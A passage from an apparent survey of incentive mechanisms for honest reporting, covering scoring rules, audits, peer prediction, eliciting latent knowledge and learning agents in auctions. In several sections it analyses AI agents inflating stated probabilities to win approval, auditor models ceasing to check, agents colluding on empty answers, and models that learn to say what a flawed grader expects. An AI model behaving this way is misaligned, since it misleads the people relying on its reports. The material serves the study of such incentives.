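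Instead of jumping at a single threshold, the chance of approval can rise steadily from zero at a report of 0.8 to certainty at 0.9 without changing any decision. The rise to 0.9 can't be more gradual than that. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a slope slightly below the required one causes only a small loss, since the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

### Charging for approval

To get honest numbers as well as right decisions, the owner can cancel the agent's interest in the outcome. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scores for experts who care about the decision their forecast leads to, with payments that compensate them for decisions they dislike. In the example, the owner would charge the agent 0.04 for each approval. Approval is then worth nothing to the agent, so only the Brier score influences its report, and the bar can go back to 0.7.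 Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every direct mechanism that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus a charge equal to what approval is worth to the agent. Where a reserve exists, the charge makes the number honest but does not improve the decisions.

The charge has to match what approval is worth to the agent. Suppose approval is really worth 0.05. After the charge it is still worth 0.01, which is enough to offset the penalty for a lie of 0.1, so changes with a belief as low as 0.6 get through. With the reserve at 0.9, the same mistake lets through only changes with a belief of at least about 0.676. If approval is worth only 0.03, the charge makes it unattractive, and agents with beliefs up to 0.8 understate their beliefs to avoid approval. The reserve would still admit beliefs above 0.727. An owner who can only estimate what approval is worth therefore makes better decisions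 with the reserve. A trainer who wrote the 0.04 into the reward can delete it, but earlier training may also have made the agent want approval.

### Approving at random

If approval is worth more than 0.09 to the agent, no reserve exists in this example, because even with the bar at 1, an agent that believes 0.7 loses only 0.3² = 0.09 in expected score by reporting 1. If approval is worth 0.25, every agent that believes more than 0.5 will report 1 to clear that bar. Lovén and Tarkoma's remedy is to approve reports of 1 only some of the time. With a 36% chance of approval, reporting 1 is worth 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, so only agents that believe at least 0.7 will do it.

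The sorting is exact again, but 64% of the good changes go to review. The owner gains about 16 cents per change, less than the 25 cents from approving every report of 1. Lovén and Tarkoma prove only that the lottery is best among rules that keep out nearly every bad change. They leave open whether a laxer rule could beat it, as one does in this example. An owner who cares about average gains does better to let in some bad changes, but has to accept the reviews if bad changes must be kept out. Every approved change also arrives with a report of 1, so the reports reveal even less than under the reserve.

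### Separating the forecaster from the party that gains

The conflict disappears if the agent that states the probability gains nothing from approval. Lovén and colleagues propose one agent that chooses the change and a separate critic that estimates the probability that the change will work. The trainer rewards the critic only with the Brier score, so the critic does best by reporting the probability it believes, and the owner can set the approval threshold at 0.7.

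The critic has to know what the acting agent knows. Suppose the critic's estimate is off by 0.05, too high or too low with equal probability. Its average Brier loss rises by only 0.0025, which a trainer might never notice, but the owner makes the wrong decision on 5% of changes, and half of those are bad changes that it runs. These are close calls, so in the example they cost about 1 cent per change. They would cost much more if a failure near the bar could be catastrophic, so Lovén and colleagues treat the critic's accuracy as the main safety requirement. The critic may also depend for information on the acting agent, which still wants approval and so has a reason to mislead the critic. The trainer also has to keep the two agents' rewards separate, as in the subsidized bargain.

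Lovén and colleagues also consider binding the agent to honest reports and passing doubtful tasks to someone competent. They assume that somebody enforces honesty, but detecting a lie takes many checked results. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, detecting an inflation of 0.2 at one stated probability takes about 150 results, and detecting 0.1 takes about 600. Detecting the 0.02 inflation that the straight-line rule produced takes about 15,000.

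## Proofs: reports that are seldom or never checked

The Brier score works only if somebody eventually marks each answer right or wrong. But a marketplace can't inspect every seller's invoices, and a developer can't verify most of what an agent says about its own preferences or about code that no engineer fully understands. A designer who can check some reports can make up for the missing checks with heavier penalties. A designer who can't check any has to compare the agents' reports with one another.

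### Occasional checks

The rice seller with a cost of $1 gains 20 cents by claiming $1.40. Suppose a marketplace inspects the owner's invoices after 5% of sales and fines any seller that overstated its cost. A seller that lies keeps the 20 cents either way and pays the fine one time in twenty, so honesty is optimal if the fine is at least 0.20/0.05 = $4. In general, if a lie gains g and is caught with probability q, the penalty has to be at least g/q.

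A flat fine of $4 deters that lie but not larger ones. A seller that claims $2 gains 50 cents, while a 5% chance of a $4 fine costs it only 20 cents on average. The fine therefore has to grow with the lie. Each cent of overstatement gains the seller half a cent, so with a 5% chance of being fined, the fine has to be 10 cents for each cent overstated.

Economists call this problem *costly state verification*, after a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend. In his model, a lender can learn a borrower's income only by paying for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract is an ordinary loan, under which the lender audits only borrowers who claim they can't repay. The marketplace can target its inspections in the same way. If half the sellers have a cost of $1 and the other half $1.40, nobody gains by falsely claiming $1. Inspecting only the claims of $1.40 doubles their inspection rate to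 10% and halves the necessary fine to $2.

An owner may not be able to pay a fine larger than the price of the rice. If the fine can't exceed $1, the marketplace has to inspect 20% of sales to deter the 40-cent overstatement, and half of all sales to deter every lie. A trainer can subtract any number of points, but an algorithm that uses only the ranking of attempts ignores the size of the penalty. A lie ranks first if no check catches it and last if one does, so a single lie among 16 attempts gains on average unless checks catch it more than half the time. An algorithm that uses the rewards still gets an uneven signal, because if all 16 attempts lie and checks catch 5% of lies, there is a 44% chance that no attempt loses a point.

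Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose an inspection exposes 90% of lies but also condemns 10% of honest reports. Lying then raises the chance of a fine by only 80 percentage points per inspection, so the fine has to be $5, and an honest seller loses an average of 2.5 cents per sale. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* gives the general condition that the product of the probability of a check, the difference between those two rates and the penalty must be at least the gain from lying. If the two rates are equal, no penalty can deter lying. The condition also covers agents that sometimes fail at what they attempt. If a tenth of honest attempts come out false and a tenth of dishonest ones come out true, the fine in the example rises to $6.25.

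### When the checker also learns from rewards

The rule that weighs the gain from cheating against the probability and size of the penalty goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, the model that audits the answers also learns from rewards. If it is rewarded for catching wrong answers, its incentive to check weakens as the answers improve.

Suppose the answering model gains 0.2 from a wrong answer but loses 4 if the auditor checks it. The auditor earns 1 for each wrong answer it catches, loses 0.1 for every check, and loses another 0.5 if the answer was right. The auditor gains from checking only while fewer than 60% of the answers are right. If more are right, it does better to stop, and then wrong answers go unpunished. The only equilibrium has 60% right answers and a 5% chance of a check. If the trainer doubles the penalty to 8, the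 chance of a check falls to 2.5% and the share of right answers stays at 60%. To raise that share, the trainer has to reward the auditor more, and a reward of 3 per catch raises it to 83%.

A trainer can avoid this by fixing the rate of checks itself. The paper proposes sending a judge every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the others. With a 5% sample, a wrong answer has at least a 5% chance of review, even if the auditor flags nothing. If the auditor flags half of the wrong answers, the chance rises to 52.5%, and a penalty of 0.38 is enough when the judge makes no mistakes.

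The paper's experiment trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the programmer, wrote programs or declined to, and the other, the auditor, wrote tests meant to expose bugs. Under one fixed set of rewards, the programmer improved but the auditor almost stopped testing, declining 99.7% of the time when measured midway through training. A controller that switched among eight sets of rewards cut the share of wrong programs from 62% of all attempts to 29%, while the fixed rewards left it at about 60%. Much of the gain came from the programmer declining hard tasks. When forced to answer, the trained programmer failed 86% of the tasks it had declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. The experiment ran each method only once and based the rewards on tests of every program, so it illustrates the loss of the auditor's incentive but doesn't test whether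 rare checks deter lies.

### Scoring one report against another

Suppose that two agents each look at a photograph of a bag of rice and judge its quality, which is equally likely to be high or low. Each judges correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Nobody will ever find out the true quality. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 2005 how to reward honest judgments in such a case. Their method, *peer prediction*, rewards each agent according to how well its report predicts the other's.

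An agent that saw "high" believes there is an 80% chance that the quality is high. The chance that the other agent also saw "high" is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The mechanism does this calculation for the agent, treating a report of "high" as a 68% forecast that the other agent will report "high", and a report of "low" as a 32% forecast. Each agent then gets the Brier loss on its forecast.

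| What the agents do | Average loss for each |
| --- | --- |
| Both report what they saw | 0.218 |
| One reports the opposite of what it saw | 0.347 |
| Both report the opposite | 0.218 |
| Both always say "high" | 0.102 |

Honesty is the best reply to an honest partner, even though the mechanism is never given the true quality. But always saying "high", shown in the last row, is also an equilibrium, because an agent that said "low" when its partner always says "high" would lose 0.462. Each agent loses less than half as much when both give this uninformative answer as when both are honest.

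*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names this as one of two main limitations of the original method. The other is that the designer has to know what the agents believed before they looked. Suppose that 90% of bags are of high quality, but the designer still assumes half are. An agent that saw "low" now expects the other to have seen "high" with probability 0.62, which is much closer to the forecast attached to "high" than to the one attached to "low", so it does better by falsely reporting "high".

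Better payments can't fix the problem in the third row. The same paper proves that, for a large class of mechanisms that don't know the agents' prior beliefs, some agreed relabelling always earns at least as much as honesty. In a relabelling, the agents swap the words and otherwise report faithfully. Language models learn the ordinary meanings of words in pretraining, so they are probably less likely to swap them than to settle on an empty answer.

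Several fixes remove the advantage of the empty answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, choose the scoring rule carefully and modify the payments slightly, so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium when there are only two possible observations, as here. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) has agents make predictions in turn and pays each for improving on the previous prediction. If they all repeat an agreed empty answer, there is no improvement to pay for, and everyone after the first earns zero.

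A third approach uses many tasks and scores two agents by how often they agree about the same bag, minus how often their reports on different bags agree. In the example, honest agents agree 68% of the time on the same bag and 50% of the time on different bags, so they score 0.18. Agents that always say "high" agree every time in both cases and score zero. An agent that always lies while its partner is honest scores −0.18. The designer no longer needs to know how accurate the agents are, but the agents have to treat all the tasks alike.

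Agents may still score higher by coordinating on an unintended signal, a point *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) credits to Gao and colleagues. Suppose half the photographs have a dark background, and both agents say "high" for those and "low" for the rest. They always agree on the same bag and agree half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5, nearly three times the honest score. Copies of one model are especially prone to this, because they share irrelevant habits as well as knowledge.

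### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) also does not require the designer to know the agents' beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so answers that are more common than people predicted score well. A log score on the predictions gives respondents an incentive to predict honestly.

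If many agents judge the same bag and its quality is high, 80% of them see "high". Those agents predict that 68% will say "high", and the others predict 32%.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80% | 58% | 0.31 |
| Low | 20% | 37% | −0.62 |

If the quality is low, the two rows swap. An agent that saw "high" thinks the table applies with probability 0.8, so it expects to earn 0.13 by saying "high" and to lose 0.43 by saying "low". This works because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, so the true answer is more common than people predict on average.

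If everyone says "high" and predicts that everyone else will, all the scores are zero. Honest respondents score higher on average if the predictions count for less than the answers. But the method needs many respondents who share the same beliefs before they see the evidence, and who draw the same conclusions about the others if they see the same thing.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models that answer in ordinary text. A separate expert model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. In the rice example, an honest report earns 0.07 on average. If both agents always say "high" and the expert knows it, the expert's forecast is 100% before and after, so the reward is zero. If the expert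 instead forecast as if the answers were honest, every empty "high" would earn 0.31. The proof covers experts that forecast correctly given how the other models answer, which a small fixed model may not do.

The proof also assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ and shows that honesty is nearly optimal if there are enough models. With moderate differences in belief (a combined value of 2 on the theorem's two measures of variation), four possible answers, and a permitted gain from lying of 0.1, the formula requires about 1,500 answering models and as many experts for 95% confidence. This theorem doesn't explain how Qiu and colleagues' training restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through deceptive training, because they used four copies of one model.

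### Betting on what others will report

Peer prediction is meant for agents that have no other reason to lie. With higher stakes, payments based on the same differences in belief can outweigh a strong reason to lie. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved this in 1985 and 1988 for sellers who face buyers with related private values.

Suppose a shop has a bag of rice for each of two buyers. The most each buyer would pay is either $2 or $1, and their limits match 68% of the time. The shop wants to charge each buyer the full limit, but a $2 buyer can save $1 by claiming $1. So the shop attaches a bet to every claim of $1. The buyer wins 89 cents if the other buyer also claims $1, and loses $1.89 if the other claims $2. On average, a $1 buyer breaks even on the bet, but a $2 buyer who claims $1 loses $1 on it, because the other buyer probably also has a limit of $2. This loss cancels the gain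 from lying, so the shop collects the full value of both bags on average.

This result also explains why Myerson and Satterthwaite had to assume that the buyer's limit and the seller's cost are unrelated. When they are related, bets can take back the profit that each side would otherwise have to receive for reporting honestly.

The bets grow as the buyers' beliefs get closer. If the limits match only 52% of the time, the buyer has to win $12 or lose $13 on a bag worth $1. If the shop has overestimated the match rate and it is really 50%, an honest $1 buyer loses 50 cents per purchase on average and would rather stay away. According to *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014), critics blame the result on the assumptions that buyers don't mind risk and that both they and the auctioneer know the exact probabilities.

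Crémer and McLean also need *convex independence*, which means that no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. For example, a third buyer who sees a 50% chance that the other will claim $2 is halfway between the first two. The average result of any bet on that claim changes linearly with this probability, so a bet that breaks even for the middle buyer can't lose money for both of the others. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls the theory a puzzle because it suggests that private information is often worthless to the people who have it. The paper shows that a designer can no longer take the whole surplus when there is enough uncertainty about what agents believe. Taking the whole surplus can also fail with infinitely many types, but *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) recounts McAfee and Reny's 1992 proof that a designer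 can still get as close as it likes under a similar condition.

### Unlimited rewards for AI agents

Bergemann and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents that both report and act. They prove that if each type of agent has different beliefs about the other agents, unlimited rewards can support any behaviour the agents are able to carry out. This condition is weaker than convex independence, so the middle buyer causes no difficulty. It is enough because a trainer can let honest agents keep a reward, whereas Crémer and McLean's shop wanted to leave its buyers nothing.

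Their reward starts with a quadratic score for how well the beliefs implied by an agent's reported type predict the other agents' reports. The trainer multiplies this score by a number Λ and subtracts the private payoff that the reported type would get from the recommended action, so that an honest agent has no personal stake in the result. An agent that takes any other action gets a reward of minus infinity.

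A lying agent can still gain if its private payoff differs from that of the type it claims to be. Honesty is optimal if Λ is at least M/δ, where M is the largest such difference and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. With M = 1 and beliefs of 68% and 32%, M/δ is about 4. With beliefs of 52% and 48%, it is about 313, and with Λ that large, chance differences in the other agent's report would make up most of the reward.

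The method can also make the type that strongly prefers long answers give short ones and the type that mildly prefers them give long ones, which was impossible with one agent. If the two types hold different beliefs about a second agent, the score can be used to distinguish them.

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two agents that each prefer a high action. The human wants both to take it in the good state and neither to take it in the bad state, and the two states are equally likely. Both agents are type H in the good state, while one is H and the other is L in the bad state. An H therefore thinks the other agent is H with probability 2/3, and an L is certain the other is H. An H's average score is 5/9 if it reports H and 1/3 if it reports L, while an L scores 1 if it reports L and 7/9 if it reports H. The mechanism recommends the high action only if both agents report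 H, so honest agents always do what the human wants.

The same rewards have a worse equilibrium, in which the first agent always reports H and the second always reports L. Each report is the best reply to the other, and both agents take the low action even in good states.

Bergemann and colleagues call their theorem a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean. It requires the designer to know exactly what every type believes about the others, and they suggest this may be a reason to look for mechanisms less sensitive to such details. They also acknowledge that current systems may lack sophisticated beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

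### Eliciting latent knowledge

Each of these mechanisms rewards honesty in a particular exchange, but a developer often also wants the agent to answer honestly in later conversations that nobody scores. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge*, where *latent* facts are those that the person asking can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem and contrasts it with a second-price auction, which reveals a bidder's value only because the auctioneer actually hands over the item.

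They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer given the agent's beliefs. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance of sunshine is honest if it says "sunny", whereas under the Brier score it would state 60%. They prove that for a capable enough agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Even a less informed agent does best to be honest if every true answer earns a reward, since the answer it thinks most probable is the one it thinks most likely to be rewarded.

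This depends on a grader that knows the truth. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and an agent earns 1 for matching the label. The engineer overlooks a certain kind of fault four times in five. An agent that thinks a program has a 90% chance of having this fault and a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.18 on average by saying "faulty" and 0.82 by saying "correct".

The lie earns more reward because the agent can predict the engineer's mistake. If the engineer instead mislabelled one program in five at random, the agent would earn 0.74 by saying "faulty" and 0.26 by saying "correct". Friedl and colleagues call a grader's mistakes *learnable* if, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the grader's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if a grader makes such mistakes in training, every agent that maximizes the reward is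 dishonest. It becomes an *evaluation simulator*, which says what the grader would say. In the engineer's case, heavier penalties make the problem worse, because the engineer judges the honest answer wrong more often than the lie.

The theorem that gives the paper its title concerns a grader that makes no mistakes in training but does make them in some situation outside it. The theorem also assumes that the training method has no way to choose between agents that perform equally well. In training, an agent that says what is probably true earns the same reward as one that says what the grader will conclude, so the method may produce either. Their answers differ only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the engineer most needs an honest answer.

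The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but gives no estimate of how often training would produce a simulator, so it is consistent with a method that usually produces honest agents. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same set of variables. Some supporting results, including the one about learnable mistakes, require that the agent's answer affect nothing but its reward, which wouldn't hold for a seller whose claims change what buyers do.

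Peer prediction replaces the engineer with other agents, but its rewards also depend only on what the agents say. It therefore can't rule out an agent that would lie about programs its peers couldn't judge. A trainer could try to detect such an agent by measuring what happens inside the models. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of such feedback but don't offer a solution.

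## Simulations: learning algorithms in rules built for honesty

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, examined whether learning algorithms become honest in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is a dominant strategy. In their model, which is similar to online advertising, each user tells a software agent what an item is worth, and the agent bids in a long series of auctions for identical items. The user can misreport the item's value to the agent, and the agent can bid something other than the value it was given.

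The agents run *regret-minimizing algorithms*. An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single fixed bid would have earned against the same rival bids. An algorithm minimizes regret if the average regret per auction shrinks towards zero as the auctions go on. Most of the simulations use a standard algorithm called *multiplicative weights*, which starts by giving every possible bid an equal weight. After each auction, it calculates what every bid would have earned and raises the weights of the bids that would have earned more. It then picks the next bid at random, favouring bids with larger weights. No agent may bid above the value its user stated.

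### Why the loser stops learning

Suppose the item is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other, and both tell their agents so. If both agents bid honestly, the first agent wins every auction and pays 0.5. In the simulation, the first agent won almost every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average. Its bids ended up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The other agent's bids covered the whole range from 0 to 0.5, and it chose higher bids slightly more often.

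At the start, both agents bid across their full ranges. Whenever the weaker agent bids 0.5, the stronger agent loses with any lower bid but would have profited from a bid just above 0.5. The stronger agent's weights on low bids therefore shrink by a constant factor every so many auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the stronger agent makes only a limited number of low bids on average, however long the series runs. The weaker agent could have profited only by beating those low bids, so once they stop, all of its possible bids would have earned zero and its weights no longer change. By then, its average bid has moved only from 0.25 to about 0.27.

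Both algorithms have succeeded at minimizing regret. No fixed bid would have earned the loser more than zero, and the winner would have paid the same price with any bid above 0.5. The second-price auction has many equilibria besides the honest one, such as bids of 0.9 and 0.1, and minimizing regret doesn't necessarily lead to the honest one. Kolumbus and Nisan found the same pattern with another standard algorithm.

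The low price gives some users a reason to mislead their own agents. A user with a value of 0.4 who faces a rival with a value of 0.5 loses every auction if it tells its agent the truth. If the user states a value of 1 instead, its agent wins almost always and pays about 0.27, so the user gains about 0.13 per auction. Exaggerating loses the user money if the rival has stated a value more than about twice the user's real one, because the average price then exceeds the user's real value.

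### First-price auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan found that users in a first-price auction do best to tell their agents their true values, even though the winner pays its own bid and an agent that bids its full value earns nothing. When the two agents have values of 1 and 0.5, the higher-value agent learns to lower its bids because it profits more by winning at a lower price. If its bids fall below 0.5, the lower-value agent could win at a profit by bidding slightly more, so it puts more weight on such bids. The higher-value agent ends up bidding about 0.5, and the other bids slightly less.

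The users in effect face a second-price auction, since the user who states the higher value wins and pays roughly the other's stated value. Telling the agent one's true value is therefore a dominant strategy, apart from a loss that vanishes over time. The agents' bids still don't reveal the users' values, because an agent told that its user's value is 1 bids 0.5.

The proof covers mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose actions that have earned clearly less so far, and it assumes that the distribution of bids converges. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that multiplicative weights doesn't need this assumption. Other regret-minimizing algorithms can reach different outcomes. For example, if both values are 1, two agents could submit identical bids in every auction, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Neither would have done better with any fixed bid, and the auctioneer would receive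 about 0.46 on average instead of almost 1.

The result also does not extend to every first-price auction. In a version with two advertising slots, where both users' true values are 1, they reach an equilibrium in which one states as high a value as possible and the other states about 0.54. Together they keep 89% of the value, compared with 69% if both are honest.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, explain more generally why a user might mislead an agent that responds well to its rivals. The agent takes the rivals' behaviour as given, but its own behaviour affects what they learn. In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 0.5 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If both tell their agents the true cost, each makes 1/6 of a unit and earns 1/36. If only one firm misstates its cost, as 3/8, its agent produces more,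 the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms misstate their costs, they end up stating 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that even a player with a dominant strategy can gain by misinforming its agent, if the player would do better by committing to another action first and letting the other player respond. In a strategyproof auction, that gain disappears only if the rivals' agents settle on their honest bids.

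### Weak and strict incentives

In a second-price auction, honest bidding is only *weakly* optimal, because other bids often earn just as much. In a *strictly* incentive-compatible auction, the honest bid earns more than any other, whatever the rival bids. The table shows the average payoff of an agent with a value of 0.5, first against a rival that always bids above 0.5, then against a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

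| Bid | Rival always above 0.5 | Random price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |

In the last column, raising a low bid always increases the payoff until the bid reaches the honest one, 0.5. A bid that is too low by e earns e²/2 less than the honest bid, so the payoff differences shrink as the bid approaches 0.5.

An exploration phase produces the same payoffs. If the stronger agent bids uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for a while, the weaker agent faces a random price and builds up a lead for its honest bid. That lead remains when the stronger agent starts winning every auction, since equal payoffs of zero leave the weights unchanged. Zhe Feng and colleagues proved that agents reach honest bidding if all of them begin by bidding at random for long enough. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues write in *Randomized Truthful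 Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) that Feng's model also draws new values for the bidders in every round, so each agent regularly meets both stronger and weaker rivals. They conclude that learning fails mainly where the same bidder stays the strongest.

Exploration depends on the agents' cooperation, but an auctioneer can change the rules instead. Aggarwal and colleagues show why the new rules have to include randomness. They prove that in any strategyproof auction without randomness, an agent using multiplicative weights that would lose under honest bidding ends up bidding below its value on average, unless it learns much faster than the winner. A faster learner can settle on its honest bid during the short period in which the winner still bids low. But an agent doesn't know in advance whether it will lose. If the agents fix their learning rates before they learn their values, the loser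 fails to learn to bid honestly at least half the time.

Their randomized auction picks one of the two bidders at random and sells to it with a probability equal to its bid. One way to do this is to draw a price uniformly between 0 and 1 and sell if the bid is at least that high. The agent's average payoff is then half the figure in the last column of the table. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based learners come to bid honestly in any strictly incentive-compatible auction. Mixing even a small share of such an auction into a second-price auction makes the combined auction strictly incentive-compatible, so in the long run a user can gain only a vanishing amount by misinforming their agent.

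Learning can take a very long time when only a small share of sales are random. Suppose 5% of auctions use the random rule, and the learning rate is the usual one over the square root of the number of auctions. After a million auctions, the random sales have made the weight on 0.5 only about twice the weight on 0.25. After 100 million, the ratio is nearly 2,500. Using more random auctions speeds up learning but loses revenue, because an item may go to the lower bidder or stay unsold.

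Aggarwal and colleagues measure this cost against the revenue from honest bids in a second-price auction. If the auctioneer uses one rule throughout, the total loss over T auctions grows at least as fast as T^(3/4) in the worst case. The auctioneer can reduce this to roughly √T by running random auctions first and then switching to a second-price auction. Cutting the average loss per auction to a tenth then takes about a hundred times as many auctions, compared with at least ten thousand times as many under a single rule. The auctioneer has to fix the switching date in advance so that bidders cannot influence it.

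### Paying learners to reach an equilibrium

An outside party, called the principal, can also pay the agents to choose particular actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* how to do this when the principal doesn't know the agents' payoffs. The principal observes what the agents do, sends them signals and adds payments that depend on their actions.

The principal first learns about the agents' payoffs. Suppose a single agent gets 0.3 from one action and 0.1 from another. The principal adjusts the payments to keep the agent's total reward as low as possible, which means paying less for actions the agent uses often. Eventually the payment for the second action is about 0.2 higher than the payment for the first, and the agent is indifferent between them. The principal can therefore infer the difference between the two payoffs from the average payments.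 Offering one payment after another and watching for a switch wouldn't work, because a learning agent also responds to what it earned long ago.

Once the principal knows the payoffs, it can steer the agents towards the equilibrium that is best for it after subtracting the payments. Over T rounds, the gap between its average result and that target shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). The guarantee holds for any algorithm that minimizes regret, so it is broader than the one for randomized auctions. However, the number of rounds needed can grow as a power of the number of combinations of actions, and two agents with 100 possible bids each have 10,000 combinations. The principal also learns only the payoffs that the agents act on, so if a user has told its agent a false value, the principal will learn that false value.

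### Side payments between the agents

Payments from other bidders can also undo honesty. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let users decide in advance how much their agents will pay one another after each auction, depending on the bids.

Suppose two users value the item at 1 and 0.5, and the stronger user's agent pays the weaker one 0.01 whenever the weaker one bids zero. Losing bids otherwise earn nothing, so this small payment makes zero the loser's best bid. The stronger user also commits its agent to a huge payment whenever the agent bids anything except 1, which keeps its algorithm at that bid. The stronger user then earns 0.99 per auction, the weaker one earns 0.01, and the auctioneer gets nothing. Neither user can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its payments. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for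 any number of bidders and any regret-minimizing algorithms, as long as the two highest values differ.

First-price auctions are also vulnerable to these payments, but less so. With the same values and mean-based agents, the stronger user does best by paying the weaker user 0.25 for each zero bid, if the weaker user pays nothing. The stronger user's average payoff rises from 0.50 to about 0.56, and the weaker user's rises from 0 to 0.25. The auctioneer's revenue falls from 0.50 to about 0.10.

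A strictly incentive-compatible auction wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If 5% of auctions use the random rule, the weaker agent earns about 0.003 per auction by bidding honestly, so it would gain more from a payment of 0.01 for bidding zero. The stronger agent would save nearly 0.5 in each of the other auctions. Strict incentives help agents that learn separately, but they have to be large to prevent collusion between agents that can pay each other.

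### When honest instructions are best

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) generalizes the question about users and their agents to any agent that turns a user's description of what it wants into an action. An action is *reachable* if some description leads to it. By choosing a description, the user in effect chooses a reachable action, so the most it can gain by misdescribing what it wants is the payoff from the best reachable action minus the payoff from the action that the honest description leads to. Honesty is best exactly when this difference is zero.

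Whether honest instructions are best for the user depends on the agent as well as on the auction. If the agent bids the value it is told, honest instructions are best in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. With the learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan study, the reverse is true. The formula applies to those agents only if an "action" means the agent's whole way of bidding over the series of auctions, because the user gains by changing what the rival learns.

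A zero gap doesn't mean the agent performs well. If an agent bids 0.10 whatever its user says, the gap is zero because no description can improve the result. In 58% of 60,000 randomly generated games, the most a user could gain by misdescribing itself was smaller than the gain from a perfect choice of action.

The theorem has a consequence for limits placed on agents, such as spending caps. Dube shows that a limit can't have all of these properties at once:

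- It is *binding*, meaning that the honest description no longer leads to the user's best action.
- It is *truthful*, meaning that an honest description still serves the user best.
- It is *capability-preserving*, meaning that the user's best action remains reachable.

If the best action is still reachable but the honest description doesn't lead to it, some other description must, so honesty isn't best. In Dube's test auction, the rival's bid is drawn uniformly between 0 and 300, and the winner pays its own bid. For a client with a value of 200, the best bid is 100. The table compares a soft limit, which counts only two fifths of the part of a bid above 40, with a hard limit, which cuts every higher bid to 40.

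| Limit | Bid after an honest description | Average payoff | Best bid reachable | Honesty best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 33.3 | yes | yes |
| Soft | 64 | 29.0 | yes | no |
| Hard | 40 | 21.3 | no | yes |

Whether honesty remains best also depends on when the limit applies. The soft limit changes the bid after the agent has chosen it. If the agent instead picks the best action from a permitted set, honesty remains best, but the user loses any better action outside that set.

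Dube extends this argument to safety measures on language models, comparing a filter on finished answers with a model that chooses the best permitted answer itself. "Best" here means best for the user, but many safety limits are meant to keep users from getting something they want, and in those cases the loss of capability is intended. The conflict matters for limits that are supposed to leave legitimate requests unaffected.

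### What Dube measured on language models

In July 2026, Dube tested 25 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as bidding agents in this auction. Dube told each model a client's value and asked it to maximize the client's expected surplus, then applied the soft limit to the bids without telling the models about it. Clients' real values ranged from 100 to 300.

On every model, honest descriptions fell short of the best reachable result by an average of 2.2 to 5.8 units. Without the limit, ideal bids would have earned 37.5 on average, so the largest shortfall was about 15% of that. Seventeen models had the same shortfall, 5.79, because they all bid half the stated value up to 300. Some smaller models had lower shortfalls, but only because they bid less accurately.

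When Dube applied the hard limit to the same bids, the shortfall disappeared for all 25 models, but clients lost an average of 16.2 units compared with ideal bidding. Dube also gave five models a menu of permitted bids and asked for the best one. Four chose correctly, which made honest descriptions optimal. The fifth, GPT-4o, usually chose too high a bid, and its shortfall was 9.4. In tests on five models, the soft limit also made honesty suboptimal in a second-price auction, where honest descriptions would otherwise have been best.

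These results illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because once a model bids half the stated value, the shortfall follows by arithmetic. Dube chose the limit, the experiment didn't measure any company's actual safety measures, and no model learned during the test. The experiment does show that current models bid well enough in a simple auction for the theory to predict where honest instructions stop being profitable.

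### From bidding algorithms to language models

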